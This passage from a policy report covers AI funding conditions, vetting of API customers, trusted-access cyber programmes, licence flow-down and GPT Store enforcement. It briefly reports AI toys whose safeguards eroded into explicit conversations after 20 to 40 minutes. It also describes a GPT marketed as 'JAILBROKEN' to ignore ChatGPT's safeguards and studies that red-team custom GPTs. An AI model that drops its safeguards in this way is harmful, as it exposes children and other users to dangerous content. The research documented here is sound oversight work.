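| Pause on research flagged as potentially dangerous gain-of-function | In force | NIH lifts it once its own requirements and the national review body are in place |
| Funding policy of July 2026 | Issued, but Harvard Medical School lists no NIH guidance yet | Institutions must have their committees, and agencies should have the new award terms, by 16 January 2027 |
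| DNA framework of 2024 | In force | It applies until the new DNA policy takes full effect |
| DNA policy of November 2026 | Issued, with NIH guidance | Recipients must buy DNA from certified suppliers by 13 July 2027, and benchtop machines by 11 October 2027 |

In a June 2025 notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH ended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and paused it everywhere else. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold after the July policy came out.

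It is hard to tell whether the agencies are late with their guidance, because the July policy gives two deadlines. One passage allows 120 days, which ended on 17 November, and another allows 180 days, which will end on 16 January.

Changes like these waste the work of recipients who try to comply early. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, institutions had prepared for an earlier oversight policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. An executive order issued the day before displaced it. DNA suppliers similarly faced a stricter screening standard due on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that deadline, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised. The White House announced the replacement policy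 about three weeks after the deadline.

Some experts also object to the substance of the gain-of-function rules, arguing in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products and allows faster review in emergencies. Whether these provisions are enough depends on how the review body, which has no public record yet, treats borderline projects.

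### What AI funders can require

An AI grant can set duties about research conduct, deployment, or both. Suppose a public grant pays for the first trial of a tool that drafts patient notes. The duties to ask patients for consent, protect their records and report failures honestly concern research conduct. The duty to have a clinician approve each note after clinics have bought the tool concerns deployment, and it begins at about the time the grant ends.

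The July policy on American life-science research does not prohibit purely computational work, even if it produces software that designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. A laboratory could therefore build a design model with federal money and offer it to the public without breaching the policy's ban. The rules apply once a researcher proposes to make a dangerous agent that such software designed. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy mentions the risks of AI but does not ban its use in hazardous projects. The White House science office will also convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

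General research funders also concentrate on how research is conducted. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) requires institutions to train funded students and researchers in the responsible conduct of research, and UKRI, the main British public research funder, expects institutions to follow a national concordat on research integrity. These duties help make a study honest and ethical, but a company could meet all of them and still sell an unsafe product. NSF's current award guide remains in effect for now, but the agency is consulting on a replacement until 27 November 2026.

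Recipients spend research credits on the provider's own API, where the provider's usage policy already applies. Unlike the conditions on a cash grant, that policy automatically continues to apply if the researcher later turns the prototype into a product on the same API.

A deployer that takes money from the UK's AI Security Institute, UKRI, NSF or Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) should check whether the award letter imposes any duty that continues after the final payment, and whether that duty covers the product or only the funded study. The funder's general policy may not answer these questions, because an individual agreement can add its own terms.

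A funder that wants to influence deployment could borrow the structure of the DNA rule. It could require grantees to rent models only from providers that meet a published standard, such as monitoring for misuse and suspending customers who break the rules. Grantees would only have to choose from a list, and an auditor could check their invoices. But someone would first have to test the providers, as NIST is due to test DNA screeners, or the list would again rest on self-attestation. The funder would also have to decide how to treat open-weight models, which grantees can run themselves, leaving no provider invoice to check.

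### Whether withholding money changes what recipients do

The best evidence on enforcement comes from a much simpler duty, which many research funders impose, to make funded papers free to read. In *Do authors comply when funders enforce open access to research?* (2018), Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto examined more than 1.3 million papers covered by the mandates of 12 funders and found that about two-thirds were freely available. The share was around 90 per cent for the US National Institutes of Health and for the Wellcome Trust, a British medical foundation, but 23 per cent for Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council.

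NIH and Wellcome both withheld money from researchers who didn't comply, which fits the idea that enforcement works. But they also differ from the Canadian council in funding biomedical research, where free access was already more common, and in supporting central archives that make it easy to deposit a paper. Many journals deposit papers there for the author. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the gap comes from the threat to funding.

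Changes within a single funder are more informative. NIH had required grantees to put their papers in its archive since 2008, but compliance had settled at about 75 per cent. It then announced that from July 2013 it would delay the next year's payment on any grant with papers missing from the archive. *Nature* reported that scientists approved more than 10,000 manuscripts for the archive in May 2013, about twice the monthly average of the previous two years. Wellcome announced in 2012 that it would hold back the last 10 per cent of a grant, and its compliance rate rose from about 55 per cent to just under 70 per cent within two years.

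Neither funder had a comparison group, and some of the NIH surge must have been old papers that researchers uploaded to clear a backlog. Still, the threat probably mattered, because the mandate and the archive had existed for years and deposits jumped when the money was at risk.

The penalty was also mild, since a researcher with a missing paper could upload it and receive the delayed payment. NIH could therefore apply the rule routinely without ruining anyone. A five-year exclusion is much harsher, and an agency that hesitates to impose it may get less compliance.

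These results carry over to AI only in part, because a published paper is easy to check. It has a title, a date and usually an acknowledgement of the funder, and anyone can search for a free copy. The funder cannot search a database to learn whether a nurse read the chatbot's answer before approving it. If a payment depends on the approval log, the company has a reason to produce a good log, which it can do even if a clinician clicks "approve" 200 times in ten minutes. DNA purchases are in between, since the funder can see from an invoice where the laboratory bought its DNA but not how well the supplier screened it. A funder can make a safety practice easier to check by asking for evidence that is hard to fake, such as the time spent on each review or the clinician's response to test cases with deliberate mistakes.

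### How far a government grant can reach

American law limits the conditions the government can place on what a grant recipient does outside the funded project. The leading case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2013. Congress had funded organisations that fight HIV/AIDS abroad, on two conditions. They could not use the money to promote prostitution, and they had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. Several American organisations challenged the second condition because they feared it would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help and restrict what they could say with their own money.

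The Court struck that condition down by six votes to two. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished conditions that define what a programme pays for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the programme. The government may decline to pay for a message but may not require a recipient to profess the government's view as its own. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that the government may reasonably choose partners who share its aims and that an organisation that dislikes the terms can refuse the money.

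In 2020 the Court held that legally separate foreign affiliates of the same organisations could not rely on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The United States can therefore set broader conditions for foreign recipients, as it has done with the Mexico City policy on abortion in health aid.

The 2013 decision would allow a federal agency to require that a chatbot it funds tell users they are talking to a machine. The agency would have much more trouble requiring the company to declare publicly, as its own belief, that AI needs stricter regulation. A rule that the company use human reviewers in all its products, including those it built with private money, falls between these examples because it reaches well beyond the grant but mainly governs conduct, while the 2013 decision concerned speech. The gain-of-function terms raise a similar question, because the 2025 order calls for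 recipients to certify that they don't fund dangerous research even with their own money. A recipient challenging such a term would probably need another argument, for example that Congress never authorised the agency to impose it.

The First Amendment does not restrict private funders. A foundation can make support for its views a condition of a grant, and the applicant's main protection is the freedom to look for money elsewhere.

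## Vetting deployers before they get access

Funders review applications before they pay anyone, but several of the largest API providers open accounts for ordinary customers within minutes and check for problems afterwards. Vetting moves some of that checking to before access is granted, when a provider can still refuse an applicant without shutting down a working product.

### Five checks, from cheapest to dearest

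The costs in the table are rough estimates of the provider's own time.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses | Cost per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | That someone can pay, and a trail to a bank | Who is really behind the account, and what they are building | Seconds |
| Verified identity | Which person or company holds the account | Intentions, competence and the product itself | Minutes, mostly automated |
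| Stated purpose | Uses that the policy bans or restricts, if the applicant is honest | Lies, and later changes of plan | Five minutes to read the answer |
| Evidence of safeguards | How the product behaved in a test | Faults outside the test, and later changes | Several hours |
| Site visit or audit | Whether staff do what the documents describe | What happens after the auditor leaves | Several days |

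Verifying a customer's identity is most useful after something has gone wrong, because it makes a ban harder to evade. If a provider bans only an email address, the customer can register another one. If it bans a named company and its directors, the owner has to set up a new company with a new director, which a determined owner can still do.

Asking applicants what they plan to build mainly helps honest ones who haven't read the policy; it won't stop a determined liar. Google forbids developers to use its API in products for minors, so a toymaker who wrote "a talking bear for four-year-olds" on a sign-up form could learn of the ban before building anything. The provider can also compare the answer with the account's later traffic. If the applicant lied, the provider can act on a clear breach without arguing about what "appropriate safeguards" means.

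A deployer's safeguards can pass a short test and still fail in longer use. In 2026 the consumer group PIRG tested seven AI toys, and two eventually held sexually explicit conversations, according to KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. The safeguards on the Alilo Smart AI Bunny began to weaken after about 20 minutes, and those on the GoLabs AI Panda after 30 to 40. Both toys might well have passed a ten-minute demonstration. The Panda also remembered earlier conversations, so switching it off and on didn't restore its safeguards. A provider that asks a toymaker for test results should ask for long conversations and for tests after a restart.

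An auditor can watch a clinician review an answer, or ask an engineer which people can change the chatbot's instructions. No provider could afford to do this for every customer, and most customers don't pose enough risk to justify it.

Providers can also save time by starting with an automated check and reviewing only the applicants it flags. Suppose 10,000 developers apply in a month and ten of them intend harm. A check that catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest will flag about 208 applicants, of whom 200 are honest. If the provider refused all 208, it would turn away 25 honest developers for every dangerous one. Giving each of them a two-hour review instead would take about 416 hours, whereas spending five minutes on every applicant would take about twice as long. The two dangerous applicants the check missed would still get access, so the provider would still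 have to monitor its customers.

### PIRG applies for developer accounts

PIRG researchers applied for developer accounts at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI for *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, a report PIRG published in March 2026. They signed up as "PIRG AI Toy Inc", according to *‘Not for Kids’*, an article in the advocacy outlet The Defender that quotes the report. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI asked for basic details such as an email address and a payment card, and had the researchers tick a box to confirm that they had read the terms. Only Anthropic asked how they meant to use its models and whether the product was for minors, Futurism reports.

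The researchers then used three of the platforms to build a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear, taking less than 15 minutes each time. Their firm's name made their plan obvious, so they were easier to spot than a toymaker with something to hide would have been. But PIRG wasn't selling a toy, so its test shows how little the companies asked at sign-up, not whether they would have caught a harmful toy later.

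PIRG also found 20 toys on sale that it linked to OpenAI's technology, including Bondu, a stuffed dinosaur for children aged four to eight, The Defender reports. Sellers claimed that at least five more used Google's Gemini models. OpenAI lets toymakers use its models if they protect children, so a toy built on them may comply with its policy, but any toy that really runs on Gemini breaks Google's rules. Some of the claims may be false, because a seller can advertise a model without using it. After OpenAI suspended FoloToy, for example, the toymaker kept advertising OpenAI's models, while OpenAI said FoloToy's access was still revoked.

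OpenAI told PIRG that it acts against developers who break its rules on minors and runs classifiers, programs that automatically sort messages by risk, to help prevent harm to minors. Futurism reported that OpenAI had earlier described keeping minors safe as the toymakers' responsibility.

Both parts of this reply are reasonable. The toymaker knows its users better than OpenAI does, and a classifier examines what the toy tells children, which is better evidence than a promise on a form. But a classifier may not flag a harmful message until after the model has produced it, and it may not detect that the user is four years old unless something in the traffic shows it. If the provider asked at sign-up, it would learn which accounts serve children and could then set its classifiers more strictly for those accounts. RJ Cross, a co-author of the report, suggested that providers at least keep a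 list of everyone who has declared a product for children. Keeping this list would take the provider almost no work.

### Trusted access to cyber models

Some of the same companies vet customers much more closely when they want help with hacking. A security tester may need a model to write an exploit, code that uses a flaw to break into a system, to prove that the flaw is real. A criminal would make the same request. Ordinary safeguards block both requests, and trusted access relaxes those safeguards for people the provider has vetted.

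OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it added higher tiers, whose members could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained for security work. Anthropic was more restrictive at the time, giving only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

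OpenAI's scheme is now part of Daybreak, its suite of security products. The company added two tiers, Blue and Red, when it launched GPT-5.6 Cyber, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports. The table shows OpenAI's rules as of 30 November 2026. "Reduced" means the model refuses fewer security requests.

| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
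|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Nobody needs to | Adults, organisations and governments | Businesses only |
| Typical work | Reviewing and patching code | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | Advanced security assessments with the owner's permission |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard refusals | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard refusals | Standard, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Reduced |
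| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with a separate approval |

On 21 November OpenAI offered reduced refusals on Astra, a general-purpose model, only to Red customers. By 30 November it also offered them to Blue users who work inside a Red-approved organisation. A Blue user's access to Astra's cyber functions therefore depends on how thoroughly OpenAI has vetted their employer. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra still requires Red approval, and the user must switch Red on for the request.

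An individual who wants Blue needs a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key, a small device needed to sign in. OpenAI also turns off password sign-in and standard email recovery for these accounts. The key protects against a thief taking over an honest person's account after approval, which vetting can't detect. Organisations may have to describe their security skills, the work they want to do and the workspace they will use. OpenAI also considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A commercial contract doesn't guarantee approval.

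Daybreak users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access, build it into a product or let outsiders use it. A company that also serves customers through the API must keep its security work in separate, internal projects. Reduced refusals are off by default until an administrator enables them for particular people or projects. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also verifies the organisation's security setup and tells API customers to check that their network addresses are on an approved list. Security companies that want to offer these capabilities to their own customers need to use the separate partner programme. Its members can include companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

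OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet the new account-security requirements or lose access. It will withdraw GPT-5.5-Cyber from the API on 1 February 2027. Its overview of Daybreak gives no expiry date for approvals, no grounds for revoking them and no way to appeal. Customers can contact support if the model blocks a clearly defensive request, but that is a much narrower remedy than an appeal. A security firm that plans its work around Red access can't tell from these terms how much warning it would get before losing that access.

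Anthropic runs a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. It began with one level of access and now has three tiers, starting with Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Organisations on Anthropic's API or enterprise plan can apply for any tier, while customers on smaller plans such as Pro and Team can apply for one called Defense Access. Users don't need approval to review code, patch known issues or look for flaws in their own software, but Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt work such as analysing malware. After Anthropic approves an organisation, an administrator assigns the programme to particular workspaces, and Anthropic flags any workspace that fails a requirement.

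ArmorCode is one company that was approved for access, and its researchers will study how separate flaws can combine into a larger risk. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* that Anthropic reviews applications itself and blocks prohibited uses even for approved participants.

Anthropic has also tied approval to record-keeping. *Cyber Use Case*, the application form, excluded organisations under "zero data retention", which means the provider doesn't store what customers send. One version of the programme's rules let API customers avoid this exclusion by setting up a separate workspace with storage turned on. Without records, a provider can't investigate what a vetted user did. But a security tester's records may describe unrepaired weaknesses in a client's systems, so keeping them also creates some risk for the client, who should know about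 it.

A provider that wanted to vet biologists could ask to see the risk assessment that the American funding policy of July 2026 already requires for possibly dangerous projects. The provider would have to review purely computational projects itself, because the policy mostly doesn't cover them.

### The case for favouring defenders

Supporters of schemes like these want developers to deliberately give defenders better cyber tools than everyone else has, an idea they call differential access. A developer can't keep attackers away from capable models altogether, because attackers can use open-weight models slightly less capable than the best ones, steal a model, or build their own if they work for a rich enough state. Supporters conclude that refusing everyone hurts defenders, who obey the rules, more than it hurts attackers, and that over time attackers would find flaws faster than defenders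 could repair them.

Supporters want developers to check users more carefully as models become more capable. A developer can offer a weak model to everyone and even encourage security teams to use it, but it should give the most dangerous models to very few organisations. In choosing them, it should consider how much society depends on each organisation and how safely each can handle the model.

These two criteria often conflict. Hospitals are frequent targets of ransomware, and patients suffer when their computers stop working, but a hospital may have nobody who can run an advanced model safely. One answer is to give the model to a small group of vetted testers instead. They attack the hospital's systems with its permission and give it a list of the flaws they find, though this helps only if the hospital has the staff to fix them.

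The case for strict vetting depends on how soon attackers can get a comparable model. If they already have one, strict vetting mostly slows down defenders. If they are a year behind, a short list of users makes more sense, because each additional account gives attackers another chance to steal access to a model they couldn't get elsewhere. Any advantage is temporary, so defenders need to use it to repair systems before attackers catch up. The right list of approved users will also change as other models improve, which is a reason to give each approval an expiry date.

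Critics object that vetting favours large, established and mostly Western organisations. OpenAI's rules give this objection some support. An independent tester, however skilled, can apply for Blue but not for Red, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. If reviewers prefer applicants who can strengthen security widely, they will tend to choose companies they have heard of. A firm in Nairobi that protects local banks may have no references that a reviewer in San Francisco recognises, and Kenya's company register may not connect to the provider's identity software. OpenAI's overview contains no figures on approvals by size or country, so it is unclear how often this happens.

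The preference for large firms is partly justified, since a company with a security team can usually protect its account better than a person working alone. But a provider can test for account security directly by requiring security keys and separate workspaces, which a two-person firm can afford. It has much less reason to treat a company's size or fame as evidence of good security.

Another difficulty is that the provider both writes the criteria and judges the applicants, some of whom may compete with it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that an independent body define the tiers and the evidence each one requires, much as engineering bodies publish standards for the internet. A refused applicant could then at least compare the decision with a published rule. Such a body would take time to set up and might struggle to keep up with rules that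 change as often as OpenAI's did in November.

### Matching the checks to the applicant

Toh and Jain would restrict access more tightly as a system becomes more capable, more autonomous and more likely to cause serious harm. They rate each system on these points and on its declared use, and the highest rating decides the access tier. An applicant for a highly capable system therefore can't get lighter checks by declaring a harmless purpose.

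Vetting deployers by the capability of the model they want to use works well for cyber tools but less well for toys. A homework app and a talking bear may use the same model, so the model's capability doesn't distinguish them. Toh and Jain's list of high-consequence domains includes aviation, defence and financial markets but not products for children, and they treat systems for general education as candidates for the lightest tier. A provider also needs to consider who will use the product and whether those users would notice that something was wrong.

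A workable approach is to ask every business customer for a card, a verified identity and a short description of the product and its users, and then add checks for specific reasons:

- If the users are children, patients or others who may not recognise a failure, the provider asks for evidence of safeguards.
- If the applicant wants capabilities that ordinary customers can't have, it must prove that it has permission for the work and that its accounts are secure.
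- If misuse could do serious damage before the provider could cut the account off, the provider pays for an audit or makes the applicant pay for one.

An unclear answer leads to the next check and not to a refusal. The table applies this approach to three applicants.

| Applicant | Evidence beyond card, identity and purpose | Provider's time | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework app for ages 13 to 17 | Results of a short test that the company runs itself | About 30 minutes | Approve, with stricter classifiers |
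| Talking toy for ages 4 to 8 | Records of long conversations, and a switch that lets parents turn the chatbot off | About a day | Approve a small first batch |
| Security-testing firm with 12 staff | Clients' written permission, a list of named users, security keys and a separate workspace | About half a day, plus an audit for the most powerful models | Approve for one year |

The company behind the homework app could ask its chatbot 50 questions, some written as if by a pupil who mentions self-harm or asks for sexual content, and send the answers to the provider, which reads a sample. The users can read and type, and a teacher or parent can look at the conversation afterwards, so somebody has a fair chance of noticing a bad answer. The question about users' age matters more than the test here, because Google's rule would exclude this app for having users under 18 but would allow a version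 for university students.

A four-year-old is unlikely to report a bad answer from a chatbot toy, and a conversation with the toy may leave nothing for a parent to read. The provider could ask for 30 hour-long test conversations, some of them continuing after a restart. Thirty conversations without a failure would rule out only failure rates above roughly 10 per cent. Ruling out lower rates could take hundreds, so the toymaker would probably have another model play the child and have a person check the results. The provider could also limit the account to a few hundred toys until the first month's traffic looks safe, much as a funder pays a grant in stages. KERO reports that the Miko robot now has an off switch for its chatbot and can still play its preloaded games without it, so such a switch is feasible. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons* reports that New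 York and California have passed temporary bans on chatbot toys, so the toymaker must also check where it can sell them.

A security-testing firm's purpose is legitimate only if the owners of the systems it tests have agreed, so the provider should ask for a few recent letters of permission. Because an applicant can forge a letter, the reviewer should phone one or two of the clients on numbers found independently of the application. The firm should list the staff who will use the model and take people off the list when they leave. It should reapply after a year with new letters.

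An independent tester with the same skills has no company for the provider to verify. A bank that has already passed the checks could sponsor the tester, give them an account in its own workspace and accept responsibility for what they do. OpenAI's ban on access for external users may rule this out, so OpenAI would have to state that sponsored contractors count as internal.

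## Making conditions bind resellers, app builders and users of open-weight models

A provider can vet only the companies that apply to it, and many deployers never do. They rent a model from a cloud platform, buy a finished chatbot from another company, or download a model's weights. The provider's conditions reach them only if everyone in between passes the conditions on.

### How a flow-down clause works

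Take the company that sells clinics a tool for drafting patient notes. It rents its model from a cloud platform, which got the model from the developer. Suppose the developer wants a clinician to approve every note. A contract normally binds only the parties to it, so the rule has to travel through three contracts:

1. The developer's contract requires the platform to impose the rule on its customers.
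2. The platform's terms require the software company to impose the rule on the clinics.
3. The software company's terms require each clinic to have a clinician approve the notes.

If the software company leaves the rule out of its own terms, a clinic that skips the approvals breaks no promise to anyone. The platform can act against the software company, and the developer can complain to the platform, but neither has a contract with the clinic. The developer can have the platform ask each customer to accept the developer's own terms before the platform switches the model on. The developer then has a direct contract with the software company, but still not with the clinic.

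The route also determines who could notice a breach and who could stop it. The table shows what each party can do technically, but a contract may forbid a party from reading the messages even if it is able to.

| How the deployer gets the model | Whom the deployer has a contract with | Who can see the messages | Who can cut access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | Developer | Developer | Developer |
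| Cloud platform that runs the model itself | Platform, and the developer if the deployer accepts its terms | Platform; the developer only if the platform shares them | Platform |
| Reseller that forwards requests to the developer's API | Reseller | Reseller and developer | Reseller; the developer may have to cut off all the reseller's customers |
| Weights on the deployer's own machines | Developer, if the licence is a valid contract | Deployer | Nobody else |

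If the platform runs the model for the note-drafting tool, the developer may see no traffic. The platform can see the draft notes but not whether a clinician approved them. The software company is therefore the only supplier in the chain that can easily check whether the rule is followed, and it would lose a customer by enforcing it.

If a reseller forwards requests from 50 customers through one account, the developer may find a dangerous request without being able to tell which customer sent it. Cutting off the reseller would also cut off 49 innocent customers, so the developer will hesitate. The reseller can avoid this by attaching a separate code to each customer's requests. The developer can then block one code without learning the customer's name, which matters to a reseller that fears losing its customers to the developer.

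Developers also distribute models through database companies and specialist model hosts. Klyman notes that the custom contracts for these arrangements often include use restrictions, but that it is unclear how much they change the developer's own policy. Amazon, which sells several developers' models through its cloud service, had two policies of its own in April 2024, a Responsible AI Policy and an Acceptable Use Policy. A deployer that rents a model from such a platform should ask in writing which policies apply and which prevails if they conflict. Without a clear answer, the safest course is to follow the strictest rule on each point.

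### Use restrictions on open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can write its restrictions into the copyright licence. Responsible AI Licences combine the broad permissions of an open-source licence with a list of forbidden uses, such as surveillance or generating misinformation. The international research groups BigScience and BigCode released their BLOOM and StarCoder 2 models under such licences. Meta wrote its own licence for its Llama models, with an acceptable use policy attached. Other developers then reused the licence. Klyman cites a count of more than 3,000 models under the Llama 2 licence on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

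These licences commonly require developers to include the original terms in their application, even if its own code has a different licence. Jewitt, Li and colleagues found this requirement in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), which compares the licences of models and the software that uses them. The requirement resembles "copyleft" in ordinary software, where anyone who shares a modified program must share it on the same terms.

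For example, a university laboratory might train a Llama model further on medical text and publish the result. A software company that downloads this version should receive Meta's restrictions with it. If the laboratory labels the model with the MIT licence, an open-source licence that does not prohibit any particular use, the company may never learn that the restrictions exist.

Whether Meta could then sue the company depends largely on copyright. A copyright owner can sue a stranger who copies the work without permission, but a contract gives the owner a claim only against people who agreed to it. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, Meta might have a claim against the laboratory for dropping the terms but probably none against the company. The doubt Klyman raises about copyright therefore affects the later links in the chain most. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt,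 Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) says the law is more settled when a developer distributes an application that uses a model, because courts have treated open-source conditions as enforceable conditions of copyright. That precedent helps with weights only if copyright covers them.

The website that hosts the model can act without settling any of this. In 2022 the YouTuber and researcher Yannic Kilcher trained an open model, GPT-J, on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful board on the forum 4chan. He let the chatbot post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded the model to Hugging Face. Gorwa and Veale (2024) recount in *Moderating model marketplaces* that Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Three days after the upload, the company's chief executive said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let people use it with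 one click. Staff later blocked all access to it.

Hugging Face could block downloads of Kilcher's model without suing him or proving that he had broken a licence, but the block could only prevent new downloads. A host that wants users to accept conditions therefore has to ask them before they download the model.

### How often licence terms disappear

Jewitt, Li and colleagues collected licence information on 1,627,519 models and 364,917 datasets on Hugging Face, up to April 2025. To trace the models into software, they took the 9,112 with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for Python files that named them. They then checked that the code loaded the model and did not just mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 code projects, which used 6,999 of the models. A scanning program identified the licences in each project.

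Of the 362,424 links between a model and a repository whose licences could be compared, 128,568 (35.5 per cent) had conflicting licences, nearly always because the repository had dropped the model's restrictive terms. The repository had the same kind of licence as the model in only 0.4 per cent of links from models whose licences restrict use, compared with 6.7 per cent for licences that forbid commercial use and 25.3 per cent for copyleft licences.

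The study measured whether terms are carried forward, not whether anyone put the models to a forbidden use. An app that omits the Llama licence may be harmless, such as a recipe app, and including the full licence doesn't prevent a programmer from building a tool for fraud. The 35.5 per cent figure is based on about 7,000 popular models, not the whole collection of 1.6 million mentioned in the headline.

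The result depends heavily on how the researchers define a conflict. They tested the same links against the European Commission's table of compatible licences, which was designed for conventional software, and found conflicts in 3.2 per cent. A table from an earlier study gave 1.1 per cent. Jewitt, Li and colleagues have good reason to prefer their own rules, because the other tables don't cover the use restrictions in AI licences. But their rules may be too strict for some projects. A program that loads a model by name often downloads it from Hugging Face when the program runs, so the repository may not contain the weights. It is debatable whether a programmer who doesn't distribute the model has to pass on its terms, and the person running the program can still read the licence on the model's page.

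Programmers might drop use restrictions because they dislike them or because they pay no attention to licences. The 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues points towards inattention. It covered only models and software under three permissive licences (MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD-3-Clause), which let people do almost anything as long as they keep the licence text and copyright notice, so nobody has to give up a use or a sale to comply.

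Even so, 95.8 per cent of the 4,077 models in the audit lacked the licence text, although their Hugging Face pages displayed the licence's name. Of the applications built on models that did include the text and a notice, only 5.75 per cent kept the notice. By contrast, 74.2 per cent of the applications had both a licence text and a copyright notice for the programmers' own work. GitHub projects have long put the licence in a file called LICENSE in the main folder, but this practice has mostly not spread to models.

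This suggests some of the loss would be easy to prevent. A website that hosts models could copy the licence file automatically when someone publishes a modified version. Jewitt, Li and colleagues estimate that choosing a different licence for the application would resolve 86.4 per cent of the conflicts they found between models and repositories. Users could then at least find out what the restrictions are, though this would not make them comply.

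Losing the text of the terms matters less when a model is available only through an API. If a programmer publishes code that calls such a model, other people normally need their own accounts to run it, and the provider can show them its terms when they sign up.

### Builders in OpenAI's GPT Store

OpenAI's GPT Store is an example of one company controlling access throughout. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that somebody has set up for a particular purpose with written instructions, uploaded files and sometimes connections to outside services. The builder publishes it in the store, but OpenAI runs the model and can remove the GPT. OpenAI reviews GPTs with software and human staff, and users can report them.

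Three studies have measured how many GPTs break OpenAI's rules anyway. To look for openly stated purposes such as fraud or writing malware, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTRACKER*, ran 10,000 common English words through the store's search. Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested how GPTs for romance, computing and schoolwork answered requests. Medical GPTs were the subject for Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*

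| | Shen and colleagues | Rodriguez and colleagues | Ogundoyin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTs examined | 755,297, collected from March to October 2024 | 782, found with words such as "girlfriend", "coding" and "homework" | 1,500 of the 6,233 medical GPTs found in January 2026 |
| Evidence | Name, description and suggested opening questions | Replies to five direct requests per GPT | Name, description and suggested opening questions |
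| Who judged | GPT-4o mini, then two people who both had to agree | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Judged in breach | 2,051 (0.3%) | 459 (58.7%) | 49.8% |
| Check on the judging | The AI's cut-off was right for 76.9% of 459 GPTs; the two people agreed on 85.66% of the cases they reviewed | The AI matched one person's verdicts on 39 of 40 replies | People agreed with the AI on 89.5–92.0% of a 20% sample |

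The percentages differ so much mainly because the researchers counted different things. Shen and colleagues counted only GPTs that advertised a forbidden purpose, so 0.3 per cent is a minimum. They also found 446 GPTs that displayed links to websites flagged for phishing, malware or spam, some of them disguised as ordinary services. Rodriguez and colleagues searched for GPTs likely to break a rule and failed any that gave one bad reply in five. About two-thirds of the academic GPTs failed, as did 98.0 per cent of the romantic group. The romantic figure is unsurprising because those GPTs were found with the word "girlfriend" and the policy banned GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship.

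Only 7.4 per cent of the cybersecurity GPTs failed, and judging errors could explain much of this. In a sample of 40 replies, the AI judge was wrong about one. If it wrongly failed good replies at that rate, about 12 per cent of compliant GPTs would fail at least one of their five tests. The sample is too small to establish the true error rate, but the calculation shows how strict it is to fail a GPT for a single bad reply. The researchers had also planned to use disguised requests, such as asking for a scam as part of a story, but dropped them because their reviewers' agreement on the replies was close to chance.

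Vague rules are also a problem for medical GPTs. Shen and colleagues left health advice out of their count because they found OpenAI's guidance on it too unclear. Ogundoyin and colleagues included it and wrote their own detailed criteria, so their figure of 49.8 per cent partly reflects their reading of the policy. They also set the pass mark by having a program sort the risk scores into two groups, which always produces a "bad" group, even if every GPT complies. Experts who reviewed GPTs near the dividing line mostly agreed with it. But the judge assessed how the GPTs were advertised rather than their answers to patients, so the study doesn't measure how often they gave forbidden advice.

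Rodriguez and colleagues compared the GPTs with the ordinary GPT-4 and GPT-4o models and concluded that most violations came from the underlying model. Builders' instructions tended to worsen existing weaknesses rather than create new ones. As with FoloToy's bear, stricter terms for the builder would therefore fix only part of the problem.

Because OpenAI controls the store, it could remove many GPTs once someone reported violations. Shen and colleagues sent OpenAI a list of 1,804 GPTs on 11 September 2024, and 1,316 of them (73 per cent) were gone two weeks later. This was the largest wave of removals in their eight months of data.

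Five builders published a similar GPT after OpenAI removed their first. One of them had named a GPT "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]", meaning that it would ignore ChatGPT's safeguards. It disappeared around the end of July 2024, and the builder brought it back as "Vortex GPT" on 3 August. OpenAI could have caught this by checking new GPTs from builders whose earlier ones it had removed.

### When a GPT passes data to another company

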